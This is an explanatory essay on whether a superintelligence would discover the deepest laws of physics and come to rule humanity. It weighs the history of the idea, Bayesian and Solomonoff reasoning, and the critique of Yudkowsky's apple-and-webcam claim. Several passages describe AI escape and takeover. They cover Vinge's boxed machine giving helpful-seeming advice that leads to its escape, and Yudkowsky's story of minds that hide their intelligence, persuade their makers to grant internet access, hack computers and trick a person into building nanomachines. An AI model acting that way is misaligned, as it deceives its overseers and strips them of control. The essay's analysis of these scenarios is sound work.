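# Would a superintelligence discover the deepest laws of nature and rule over humanity?

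## The claim and the assumptions behind it

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all fields of thought. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word roughly that meaning in 2014, and most people who use it now have machines in mind. One popular claim is that such a machine would quickly work out the fundamental laws of nature and then be sovereign over humanity. Some people put this more loosely, saying that the machine would crack "the codes of the universe" and then rule. The fundamental laws are the basic rules from which the behaviour of matter, forces and spacetime follows. Sovereignty here means holding a final authority that no person, state or group could overrule or take back.

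No one person seems to have originated the claim in this form. But people have argued for each half since the 1950s, and a few have argued for both, generally with conditions that others leave out when they repeat the claim.

### Where the two halves come from

Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes an early version of the political worry. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing warned that a machine might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people kept it subservient, for instance by switching off the power at strategic moments, Turing expected the species to "feel greatly humbled", which is a prediction about pride more than government.

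The statistician I. J. Good, Turing's wartime colleague, linked scientific progress by machines to human survival in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He imagined a machine that could design a better machine, which would then design a better one again. People would then hand over all the problems of science and technology to the machines, and the result might be utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

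Three years later, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more, and one with a baby Newton's only a little more than that. People would then teach the young Newton how it works and ask it for a larger and cheaper design, and science would advance faster than it ever has. Good also thought that if America and Russia built the first two such machines, the pair would presumably decide to merge, which he called "a possible route to world government". Yet he wanted the United Nations to control the merged oracle, so people would still be in charge, at least formally. His guess for the date was 1978.

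The editor of the volume raised two doubts. Some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them, and human scientists might get clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. The editor's example was psychical research, which is a poor one, but the general worry doesn't depend on it.

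Good's best-known version of the claim is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better ones. The result would be an "intelligence explosion", meaning rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make. The writer James Barrat, on Gizmodo, and many others point out that this passage appears in nearly every discussion of the subject. People tend to forget its proviso that the machine be "docile enough" to explain how to keep it under control.

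The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge rejected the proviso. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he told a NASA symposium that superhuman intelligence would probably arrive between 2005 and 2030 and that the human era would end shortly after. He argued that people could not keep such a machine confined, and asked the audience to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would surely think of helpful advice that also led to escape. Vinge argued that building strict rules into the machine would not work either, because the rules would make it less capable and competition between makers would favour machines without them.

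In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues by analogy. Humans have cleverer brains than gorillas, so the gorillas' fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Bostrom concludes that humanity's fate would come to depend on a superintelligent machine in the same way. Elon Musk makes the same point using chimpanzees, and according to NDTV, he expects AI to be in charge of the world by 2036. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes a more conditional claim. In a January 2026 essay reported by Fortune (2026), he compared powerful AI to a country of geniuses that would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if for some reason it chose to try.

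The physics half of the claim has a separate origin. Hawking (1994), in *Black Holes and Baby Universes, and Other Essays*, includes a 1980 lecture on whether the end was in sight for theoretical physics. The lecture closes by warning, half-jokingly, that at their current rate of development computers might "take over altogether" in the field, so the end might be in sight for theoretical physicists, if not for their subject. Hawking also expected a final theory rather soon. Horgan (2025), in *The End of Physics?*, recalls the predicted date as 1999, but no such theory came.

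Heads of AI companies have since taken up the theme. McDowell (2026) recounts that Demis Hassabis pitched DeepMind to investors in 2010 as a plan to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. In a conversation published as Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), Hassabis hopes AI "could help" answer what time is, what gravity is, and how both fit with the quantum world. Sam Altman of OpenAI went further in 2024, in a post quoted by Fortune (2024), which said he expected "the discovery of all of physics" to become commonplace eventually, though incrementally. Windows Central's *Sam Altman says that if GPT-8 were to solve quantum gravity* (2025) reports that a year later Altman suggested a test for general intelligence to the physicist David Deutsch: a future model would qualify if it solved quantum gravity and could explain how and why it had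 done so. Deutsch agreed, but their agreement is not evidence that any model will pass the test.

The claim has a serious intellectual history, but the confident version is stronger than what most of these people said. It changes "eventually" to "quickly" and leaves out the condition "if it chose to".

### Two things "the codes of the universe" could mean

One meaning of "the deepest laws of nature" is the laws that nobody has discovered yet. Physicists have general relativity for gravity and quantum mechanics for the very small, but no tested theory that covers both.

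The other is what follows from laws that physicists already know. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was a huge advance of this kind, but it added no new fundamental laws. The physics of protein folding was familiar long before AlphaFold, but an average protein has around 10^300 conceivable shapes. AlphaFold learned which ones are plausible from about 150,000 structures that biologists had measured over several decades, and DeepMind then ran it on some 200 million proteins.

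People confuse the two meanings because a complete set of laws sounds like a complete set of answers. In *Gödel and the end of physics*, Hawking defines a complete form of the laws as rules that would "in principle" let us predict the future to arbitrary accuracy if we knew the state of the universe at one time. In practice, prediction can fail even when the laws are known. Newton published the law of gravitation in 1687, but three bodies pulling on one another can still move so chaotically that tiny errors in the starting positions ruin a long-range forecast. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei uses the same example and expects that even an incredibly powerful AI could predict such systems only marginally further ahead.

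The two kinds of work also differ in how people can check them. A patient reader or a proof-checking program can find a mistake in a derivation by going through its steps. A mistaken law can be mathematically flawless, so that only an experiment would reveal the error, perhaps one that nobody can build. In the 1980 lecture, Hawking estimated that experiments of the day could reach about 10^10 electronvolts, while quantum effects on gravity should become unmistakable at 10^28.

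There may also be no deepest laws to find. Hawking listed three possibilities: a complete unified theory, an infinite sequence of theories each covering a wider range of observations than the last, or no theory at all beyond a certain point. He favoured the complete theory, but if the sequence is infinite, a superintelligence could find deeper laws than any physicist and still never reach the deepest ones.

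### Three things "sovereign" could mean

In its weakest sense, ruling over humanity means being stronger than any one state. Amodei describes this case in his January 2026 essay, where, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he asks readers to imagine some 50 million geniuses appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. A new great power would be alarming, but there are already several, and none of them governs the planet. The others can ally against the new one.

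A much stronger meaning is being able to defeat all humans together. This is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in capability large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) places this idea at the centre of the "dominance doctrine", the view that whoever first builds a sufficiently advanced AI could easily neutralise every opponent. Believers in this doctrine assume that the operators keep control of the AI, so the sovereign would be a government or company using the AI as its instrument. The operators lose control only in what the paper calls the "extinction doctrine", and that outcome is not quite sovereignty either, because the AI would have no one left to rule.

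Ruling can also mean having authority in the ordinary political sense, where people accept that someone has the last word. Military victory doesn't guarantee this authority, and an adviser with no army might gain it if people follow the advice for long enough. Good raised this possibility in 1962, when he remarked that sensible suggestions from machines in "impressive status-acquiring boxes" could give the world an effective deus ex machina. But people who grant authority can usually withdraw it. The claim would come true in full only if they lost that option, either through force or because they had become too dependent on the superintelligence to withdraw its authority in practice.

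Bostrom also uses "sovereign" as a technical term, which causes some confusion. His book sorts AI systems into what *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary, calls "castes". An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and waits for the next. A sovereign, in the definition quoted in a reader's notes on *Superintelligence* (2020), has an "open-ended mandate", meaning that it acts without waiting for orders and may pursue broad, long-term goals. The term describes what a system does, not how much power it has, so a weak system could be a sovereign, and an oracle that everyone obeyed could have enormous power.

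### The chain of assumptions

For the whole claim to hold, six things have to be true.

1. Engineers, or AI systems themselves, can raise machine intelligence far above the human level.
2. That much intelligence is enough to find the fundamental laws.
3. The search is quick.
4. The machine can turn what it learns into physical capability, such as weapons, factories and energy.
5. That capability exceeds anything humans can do to resist.
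6. The machine uses it to rule.

For decades, the assumption that intelligence can go far above the human level looked like the most speculative one on the list, but it looks less so now. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, worked out together with the AI model Claude, and Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. The computer scientist Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, something most 17-year-olds learn to do in about 20 hours, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports. Both men have a point. Success in one field, however hard, doesn't meet the definition of superintelligence, which requires superiority in virtually all fields. But driving is an odd test of whether a machine can do theoretical physics.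 Vinge distinguished two ways a mind could be superhuman. A weakly superhuman mind is a human-level one running very fast, while a strongly superhuman mind is better in kind. He doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight.

Amodei, who expects AI to transform the world, makes the best-developed case against the step from great intelligence to quick discovery. He borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, more pilots hardly help. In the same way, more intelligence stops helping when something else runs short. Particle physicists, for example, are very ingenious and have plenty of theories, but accelerators give them too little data to choose between the theories. Amodei writes that it is "not clear" they would do drastically better if they were superintelligent, except perhaps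 by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Discovery also takes time because many experiments have to follow one another, each building on the last, and processes in materials and living cells can't be rushed.

He does not think these limits are fixed. Intelligence can design better instruments or find ways around slow experiments, so what blocks progress this year may not block it in twenty years. He also rejects the opposite extreme, that data and social friction leave little for superior intelligence to do. The remaining disagreement is about how long it takes to get around the limits, which probably differs from one science to the next. Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, quotes Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, as also listing experimentation among the remaining gaps, alongside know-how and "plumbing".

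The powerful AI in Amodei's essay has no body. It works through computers, which let it operate existing robots and laboratory equipment, order materials and give instructions to people. At first, its physical power therefore depends on other people and their equipment, and those people may object to how it is used. People who hold what Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine doubt that this power will ever grow into supremacy. They expect AI to take over much or even most human work without giving anyone the military means to prevail over all others.

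Even if each of the six assumptions is likely, it may be unlikely that all of them hold. For illustration, if each has an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all six hold is 0.8^6, or about 26%.

### Why ruling does not depend on physics

That calculation treats the claim as a single chain of assumptions, but a machine could take control using known science, without discovering new laws. That route needs only four assumptions, which gives a chance of about 41% with the same invented odds. It is therefore a mistake to worry less about a machine taking control because the discovery of new laws seems far-fetched.

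The arguments for machine rule do not depend on discovering deeper laws of nature. Vinge's prisoner escapes by talking. The weapons Amadori and colleagues list include engineered diseases, advanced cyberattacks and coordinated swarms of drones, none of which requires a new theory of gravity. In Bostrom's example, humans had power over gorillas long before Newton, through planning, language, tools and numbers.

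Deep knowledge also does not necessarily bring power. Einstein completed general relativity in 1915 and gained no military power from it. A final theory might differ from present theories only at energies near 10^28 electronvolts, in which case engineers would learn almost nothing new from it about anything they can build. Or it might reveal an effect at reachable energies that nobody has thought of. No one can know this in advance, which is a reason not to assume that the deepest knowledge gives the most power.

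A machine able to discover the deepest laws of nature would very likely be good at strategy too. Evidence of great intelligence should therefore raise the probability both that it would discover those laws and that it would rule over humanity, but neither outcome follows from the other.

### Priors and updating

Several of the arguments about what a machine could discover rest on Bayesian updating, a rule for changing one's mind. Good was a committed Bayesian. Barrat reports that he gave the existence of God a small positive probability, so that new evidence could still teach him something. The probability a person gives to a hypothesis before seeing the new evidence is the prior. After the evidence comes in, the rule is:

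new odds = old odds × (how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true ÷ how probable it is if the alternative is true)

Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and the prior probability that it is two-headed is 1 in 100, or odds of 1 to 99. It then lands heads ten times in a row. A two-headed coin would always do this, while a fair coin would do it with probability 1 in 1,024, so the odds that the coin is two-headed rise to 1,024 to 99, a probability of about 91%. If the prior had been exactly zero, the probability would have stayed at zero after any number of heads.

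A third candidate is an ordinary coin with a hidden weight that makes it always land heads. The two-headed coin would also always land heads, so no number of tosses can change the odds between those two. Philosophers call it underdetermination when several theories fit all the available evidence. A cleverer observer would think of the hidden weight sooner and use all the information in the tosses, but somebody would still have to turn the coin over to find out which kind it is.

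### Which case tests which assumption

| Case | Assumption it tests |
|---|---|
| Inferring relativity from a falling apple | Intelligence is enough to find the laws, even from very little data |
| A neural network trained on planetary orbits | A system that predicts well has found the law behind its predictions |
| The 2026 proofs in mathematics | Machine intelligence can go far above the human level, and success in mathematics carries over to other fields |
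| Theoretical physics in 2026 | Intelligence is enough to find new laws, as well as to calculate with known ones |
| Weather forecasting | Whoever knows the laws can predict what happens |
| AI research done by AI | Capability can grow far and fast |
| The atomic bomb | A discovery in physics becomes physical capability, and then political power |
| Molecular assemblers and robot factories | A machine can gain physical capability without lasting human help |
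| The Spanish conquests | Superior capability overcomes all resistance |
| AI agents in 2026 | A capable system acts against human authority, and people fail to stop it |

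## Inferring relativity from a falling apple: a thought experiment

*That Alien Message*, a short story published online in 2008, makes a bold claim about how much a mind could learn from very little data. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, writes about AI and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame. General relativity treats gravity as a curvature of space and time, whereas Newton treated it as a force that masses exert on each other across a distance.

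### The story

The thought experiment takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on today's scale and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, one every second, each growing brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256. If brighter is 1 and dimmer is 0, the changes form a message. The bits come in groups of 32, and the pattern roughly repeats after 16,384 bits, so people work out that the message is a grid with 512 cells to a row. The changes stop after a month and a half, and the roughly 4.2 million bits turn out to be a single picture of another universe.

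The second picture comes ten years later. By then, some physicists think the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space, flattened onto two dimensions. Others think it encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that changes step by step under simple rules. To catch theories that merely fit the bits they already have, the physicists show the first 32 rows to brilliant students who have never seen the grid, and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224. The first 128 bits of the second picture rule out the leading automaton theories. The third picture lets physicists measure acceleration, and they have to make major changes to their equations. They learn little from the fourth, and the next three look almost exactly as they expect.

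The people in Yudkowsky's story then conclude that they live in a simulation on the aliens' computer, which puts them in the position of an AI and the aliens in ours. Over millennia the aliens wave their tentacles, trying to teach the humans to say "rock". The humans decide that the aliens aren't very bright, hide their own intelligence, and eventually learn how to reply. They talk the aliens into giving them Internet access, break into computers, read physics papers, and trick someone into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. From then on they are out of their makers' control. All this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans, so the humans are living about 60 billion times faster, compared with a million times faster for Vinge's imprisoned mind.

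Yudkowsky gives his geniuses a lot of help. They already have a science based on observations of their own universe before the first star flickers, and then they have ten years to study each frame. Even after millennia they don't fully know the aliens' physics, and they learn a good deal more by reading about the aliens' experiments. The story supports the idea that a fast mind could outwit its makers more than it supports the idea that such a mind could deduce a universe from a few pictures.

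### How much a bit can rule out

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his data. He accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from a given amount of data, since one new bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But he thinks this limit is far above anything people have achieved.

To see why, suppose that every hypothesis predicts the next bit with certainty, and that the hypotheses predicting a 1 have a total probability of p. If a 1 arrives, the observer can discard the others, which had a probability of 1 − p. If a 0 arrives, the observer discards p. On average:

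expected probability ruled out = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This reaches its maximum of one half when p is one half. A very surprising bit can rule out much more, but such bits are rare enough that the average never exceeds one half.

In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky calculates that picking the right hypothesis out of 100 million takes about 27 bits, because 27 halvings are enough to narrow about 134 million possibilities (2^27) to one. One picture in the story holds 4.2 million bits. If each bit could halve the remaining possibilities, the picture would be far more than enough to single out any law of physics ever written down.

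Yudkowsky also acknowledges that a bit carries no information about anything it doesn't correlate with. Most of the bits in a film of an apple describe the apple's colour and shape and the light in the room. Many others repeat information from earlier bits.

The ideal that Yudkowsky has in mind is Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It treats every computer program that could have produced the data as a hypothesis, and gives shorter programs a higher prior. *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) sets out the formula, which in words is:

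P(x) = the sum of 2^(−length in bits), over all programs whose output begins with x

A program that is ten bits shorter than its rival starts with 1,024 times the weight. As new data comes in, the method drops programs that predicted something else. To predict the next symbol, a, it divides P(xa) by P(x), where x is the data so far. This is in effect a vote among the remaining programs, with the shortest counting most.

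*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), which advocates this approach, argues that the computable hypotheses include essentially any natural environment anyone could conceive of. A theorem also supports this optimism. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains that a weighted mixture of predictors never does worse than any one of them by more than a fixed amount, which depends only on that predictor's starting weight. If a program containing the true laws has a starting weight of 2^−1000, then not knowing the laws in advance adds at most 1,000 bits of prediction error, however long the data goes on.

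No computer can carry out the method. The philosopher Hilary Putnam found the basic reason in 1963. Suppose a computable predictor eventually learns every computable pattern. We can build a sequence by asking it for the probability of each possible next bit and always supplying the bit that it rates no more likely than the other. The predictor is computable, so this sequence is too, yet the predictor never learns it, which contradicts the supposition. Programs can approximate Solomonoff's method, but, as *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out, the approximations lose its main attraction, the guarantee of learning every computable pattern.

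Program length also depends on the programming language. General relativity would be short in a language that has curved geometry built in, but might take pages in another. Sterkenburg notes that a change of language can alter the complexity of a particular piece of data by any amount. The differences become negligible only as the data keeps growing, and three frames of an apple are too little data for that.

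Nobody can cite Solomonoff induction as a machine that would guess general relativity, because no such machine can exist. This doesn't prove that a superintelligence couldn't guess the theory, since Einstein found it without being a universal learner.

### Two apples and a breeze

The most detailed reply came in April 2023 from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. In it, titotal assumes that the superintelligence can decode the image format and accepts that it could discover from two frames that objects exist in three dimensions, because as an apple turns, the points near its middle shift more than the points near its edge. A third frame would show that motion can speed up. Returns then diminish quickly, since by the twentieth frame the apple's steady acceleration is already clear and the twenty-first adds almost nothing. A better camera doesn't necessarily provide more information.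 Even a 400-megapixel photograph is black if the lens cap is on.

Under Newton's law of gravity, all masses attract each other. titotal calculates that two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart pull on each other with a force of about 2 × 10^-12 newtons (2.7 × 10^-12 is closer), but then forgets to divide by the mass of the apple and gets an acceleration more than ten times too small. The correct figure is about 2.7 × 10^-11 metres per second squared. Left alone in empty space, each apple would move just over a nanometre in the first ten seconds, and the two would meet after a little more than a day, rather than the five days titotal gives. The error doesn't affect the argument, because a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, several billion times the attraction.

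So the webcam would record two apples falling side by side at the same rate, with no visible tendency to approach each other. To an observer who has never heard of the Earth, this looks like evidence against universal attraction. To save Newton's law, the machine would have to suppose that an object about 10^25 times as massive as anything in the picture lies somewhere out of view. A mind that has thought of attraction between masses could easily think of planets, and it would have no reason to assume that the picture shows everything that exists. But other explanations need no hidden planet. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, objects might respond to some unseen property like electric charge, or things might just naturally accelerate downwards. The camera might also be inside a spaceship that is speeding up.

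The spaceship is a slightly awkward example for titotal's side, because Einstein used the same idea. Nobody in a closed room can tell gravity from steady acceleration by watching things fall, and that was one of the starting points for general relativity. A mind that noticed how well the spaceship explains the film would have a promising start toward the theory, though it still couldn't tell whether the film was shot in one.

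An observer couldn't work out the exact form of Newton's law from the film either. Gravity weakens with the square of the distance, but over a one-metre fall near the ground this change shifts the apple by only about 50 nanometres. The film would look the same if gravity weakened with the cube of the distance or didn't weaken at all. An observer who knows that space has three dimensions might still favour the square, because an influence that spreads evenly in all directions weakens at that rate. That is a good reason to rank the inverse square highly, but nothing in the film supports it.

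Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between ordinary objects in 1798. He used lead balls weighing up to about 160 kg and a torsion balance, which is a rod hanging from a wire that twists in response to very small forces, and he enclosed the apparatus to keep out draughts. titotal argues that nobody performs this kind of experiment by accident. It requires isolating one influence from all the others and building equipment on the right scale, neither of which happens when someone points a webcam at an apple.

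titotal had also played a trick on the reader. The post opens with a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and invites people to think about how a superintelligence could get relativity out of them. Both are computer graphics, made by software that contains neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's. A machine that confidently deduced general relativity from those two images would have been wrong about the world they came from.

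### Proposing a law and confirming it

titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the machine would give Newtonian gravity a high probability after three frames, and could give general relativity a decently high one after a single frame of the apple and one of a blade of grass. Yudkowsky claimed less than this. He wrote that general relativity would be a hypothesis under direct consideration, "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". In *Changing the Definition of Science*, also from 2008, he describes the route he has in mind. The machine notices that the distance the apple falls grows with the square of the time, invents calculus, and arrives at Newton's laws. It dislikes the way Newton's gravity acts instantly at a distance and looks for a theory in which influences travel from place to place. That leads it to a universal speed limit, and then to the thought that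 general relativity "might be worth testing".

A film can prompt someone to propose a theory that the same film could never confirm. Newton's law and general relativity predict almost exactly the same fall, so by the updating rule the film leaves the odds between them almost unchanged, and which theory is more probable still depends on the prior. titotal knew about the weaker reading but found it uninteresting, because a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations, and what matters is whether the machine knows enough to use them.

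The monkey comparison is a little unfair, because a short list that includes the right answer is very useful. Yudkowsky makes this point himself in *Einstein's Arrogance*. A scientist needs most of the evidence just to pick the right equations out of the enormous number of possible ones, and relatively little more to become confident in them. If Einstein had enough evidence to single out general relativity, he probably had enough to be nearly sure of it.

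But if singling out a theory takes evidence, the webcam claim is harder to defend, because three frames contain very little that bears on relativity. A machine with unlimited computing power could consider every theory before the apple had moved, including general relativity and an endless number of wrong theories. The claim is interesting only if the machine would rank general relativity fairly high among them, and that depends on how simple the theory is.

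Some readers argued that it might be very simple. Einstein's field equations fit on one line:

R_μν − ½ R g_μν + Λ g_μν = κ T_μν

The left side of the equation describes the curvature of spacetime, and the right side describes the matter and energy in it. People find Newton's law easier, but they learn flat geometry at school, and a mind equally familiar with curved geometry might see little difference. titotal answered that anyone programming a falling apple would use a constant acceleration and ignore both theories. The readers objected that this confuses a law that is quick to compute with one that is short to state, and that Solomonoff's method rewards only shortness. They were right about the method, but "everything accelerates downwards at the same rate" is also shorter than either theory. General relativity could score better only by explaining other things the machine has seen, and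 three frames contain hardly any.

A program that reproduces the film also has to describe the apple, the light and the camera, and that description is probably much longer than the laws. A program with the wrong laws could therefore be shorter overall if its description of the scene is slightly simpler.

Defenders of the claim can reply that a photograph contains more than motion. It also contains shadows, colour fringes from the lens, and perhaps drops of water that bend the light. A very able mind might work out from these how light behaves, and the laws of light do lead towards relativity. This seems to me the best hope for something like Yudkowsky's claim. But it would be hard to recover a spectrum, because a webcam stores only three colour values for each point, measured through filters whose properties the machine hasn't been given.

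People are good at finding structure in strange data. In 2022, members of the online forum LessWrong held a contest to decode an invented alien message, a file of numbers generated by a hidden rule. They solved it in two days, though the organiser had allowed two weeks. But the file used a standard number format and contained every number the rule had produced, whereas a webcam records a few blurred measurements of a very small part of the world.

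### How much film it would take

It is possible to estimate how much film a machine would need to confirm general relativity from the apple's motion alone. At the Earth's surface, the typical size of relativistic corrections to Newton's theory is

GM ÷ (rc²) ≈ 7 × 10^-10

where G is the gravitational constant, M and r are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. If the correction changes the apple's acceleration by that fraction, then at the end of a one-metre fall the apple will be about 0.7 nanometres from where Newton's theory puts it.

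Suppose the webcam can locate the apple to within 1 mm, and that the errors are random and follow the usual bell curve. The shift is then 7 × 10^-7 of the error. For errors of this kind, each frame is expected to raise the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of the true theory by half the square of that ratio:

½ × (7 × 10^-7)² ≈ 2.5 × 10^-13

Going from even odds to 20 to 1 means raising the log odds by ln 20, or about 3.0. At 2.5 × 10^-13 per frame, that takes about 1.2 × 10^13 frames. At 30 frames a second, that is 4 × 10^11 seconds, or roughly 13,000 years of video.

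Those 13,000 years would provide only about 4.3 bits for deciding between Newton and Einstein, since 2^4.3 is about 20. The film would contain an enormous number of bits, but nearly all of them would be irrelevant to that question.

The estimate understates the difficulty. It treats every frame as if it caught the apple at the bottom of its fall, where the shift is largest. A one-metre fall lasts 0.45 seconds, or about 14 frames, and allowing for the smaller shifts in the earlier frames makes the film about five times longer. The estimate also assumes that errors cancel out over trillions of frames. Real cameras also have constant errors that don't cancel, and a lens that stretched the picture by one part in a billion would hide the effect however long the film ran.

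A bigger problem is that the machine can't calculate how fast the apple should fall under Newton's theory. To calculate the acceleration, g, it would need the mass and radius of the Earth to about ten digits, and it has neither. It can only choose the value of g that best fits the film. A correction of 7 parts in 10^10 then changes the fitted g by about as much as holding the apple 2 mm higher would, and Newton's theory with the adjusted g fits the film as well as Einstein's.

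After that adjustment, the only remaining difference is in how the acceleration changes during the fall, and it is roughly one part in 10^16. The amount of film needed grows with the square of the precision required, so the machine would have to watch apples for far longer than the universe has existed.

This applies only to one method of observation, and better instruments can easily measure the effect. Mercury's orbit slowly rotates, and after allowing for the pull of the other planets, astronomers found 43 arcseconds of rotation per century that Newton's theory didn't explain. An arcsecond is only 1/3,600 of a degree, but the discrepancy builds up with every orbit, and astronomers had generations of telescope records. General relativity accounts for the full discrepancy. A superintelligence could have quickly confirmed the theory with those records, but not by thinking about the apple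 alone.

### Starting from the human record

Einstein had much more than an apple to work with. In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky argues that Einstein reached general relativity with almost no new data about gravity, by studying the other laws of physics and asking what sort of law would fit them. Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism contain a fixed speed, the speed of light. Experiments had found that an object's resistance to being pushed always matches the pull of gravity on it. Einstein thought that no one in a closed room should be able to detect the room's absolute motion, and looked for the simplest theory with that property. In Yudkowsky's terms, Einstein had a prior about the character of physical laws in general, which he had refined using the laws he already knew.

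titotal accepted much of this in the discussion that followed, agreeing that general relativity is a natural next step for someone who knows what Einstein knew. The machine in front of the webcam doesn't know any of it. Maxwell's equations summarise decades of work with magnets, wires and batteries, so a scientist who reasons from them is using a great many experiments that other people have already done.

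Yudkowsky probably makes Einstein's path look smoother than it was when he says that Einstein needed no further evidence to put him back on track. According to the University of Maryland's *General relativity and its tests*, Einstein first tried to modify the law of gravity in 1907 and presented the final version in November 1915. In 1913, he and his friend Michele Besso tested an earlier version of the theory on Mercury's orbit and got 18 arcseconds, less than half of what they needed. Einstein later cited this as one reason he abandoned that version. Yudkowsky does warn that history remembers the people whose armchair reasoning turned out to be right and forgets most of the others.

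Still, Einstein's reasoning was extraordinary. *Lessons from Einstein's 1915 discovery of general relativity* (2015) points out that hardly anyone else thought Mercury's orbit required a new theory of gravity. In 1915, nobody had observed, or even thought of, most of the phenomena that have since confirmed general relativity. If a human could get that far ahead of the evidence, a superintelligence with the same literature might have done it in much less than the eight years Einstein took.

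A real AI would have access to recorded human knowledge, and titotal concedes that no actual system would be anywhere near as constrained as one that has seen only two images. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind has proposed training an AI only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (The Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*, 2026). Semafor reported in June 2026 that AI models at that time would probably fail this test. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader version, in which a committee of experts picks a historical breakthrough and the AI gets all the knowledge that came before it and nothing that came after.

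The difficulty is keeping later knowledge out of the training text. If most of the work of discovering relativity is singling out the right theory, one stray sentence about curved spacetime could give the machine most of the answer. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes an attempt to build a suitable model, called TypewriterLM, from historical text. The researchers measured how well it and similar models predicted text about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, expecting each model to do worse on events after its cutoff date. The models generally showed no sign of later knowledge. Because this measure can't rule out a leak, the researchers also asked the models about the events directly. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff is a sign that modern text has got into the training data.

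An AI that passed Hassabis's test would have proposed general relativity from the human record. It could then have checked the theory against Mercury's orbit, because astronomers had measured the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century in its precession before 1911. For a new theory of quantum gravity, there may be no existing measurement to check against.

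## A neural network trained on planetary orbits

In the early 1600s the astronomer Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict where a planet would be without knowing why it went there. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and the same force accounted for tides and falling objects. For most everyday purposes Kepler's rules predict the planets about as well as Newton's law, so you can't tell from a good forecast which of the two produced it.

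The difference between predicting nature well and finding its laws matters because neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, learn largely by prediction. A machine could get better at predicting nature without finding its laws.

### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with a transformer, the type of network used in most chatbots. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. For each system, the network received 1,000 positions, recorded either a week or six months apart, and learned to predict the next position. They divided each axis into 7,000 bins and gave the network bin numbers instead of exact coordinates. The training data contained 20 billion of these numbers.

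The network's predictions for solar systems it had never encountered scored above 0.9999 on R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that each planet stays put.

The researchers then gave the network some extra training to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our solar system, supplying the correct force at 1% of the points. A network that already used something like forces to predict orbits should have needed only a few examples, but this network's predictions were poor. A much simpler method, given the true masses, positions and velocities, did well with the same 1%, so the examples were enough for a learner that started from the right quantities.

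Vafa and colleagues describe the problem as one of inductive bias, the kind of answer a learner tends to give when several fit the data. Inductive bias works much like a prior. They also trained the network on 100 other small tasks, each based on a simple function of the masses, positions and velocities. The network often gave similar answers for solar systems in very different states, and different answers for systems in nearly the same state.

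### Searching for a formula

To find out what law of gravity the predictions implied, the researchers used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Kepler's third law, T² = a³, is an example of such a formula. It links the length of a planet's year, T, measured in Earth years, to the planet's distance from the Sun, a, measured in multiples of the Earth's distance.

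| Planet | a | T | T/a | T/a² | T²/a³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.52 | 1.88 | 1.23 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 2.28 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.45 | 3.09 | 0.32 | 1.00 |

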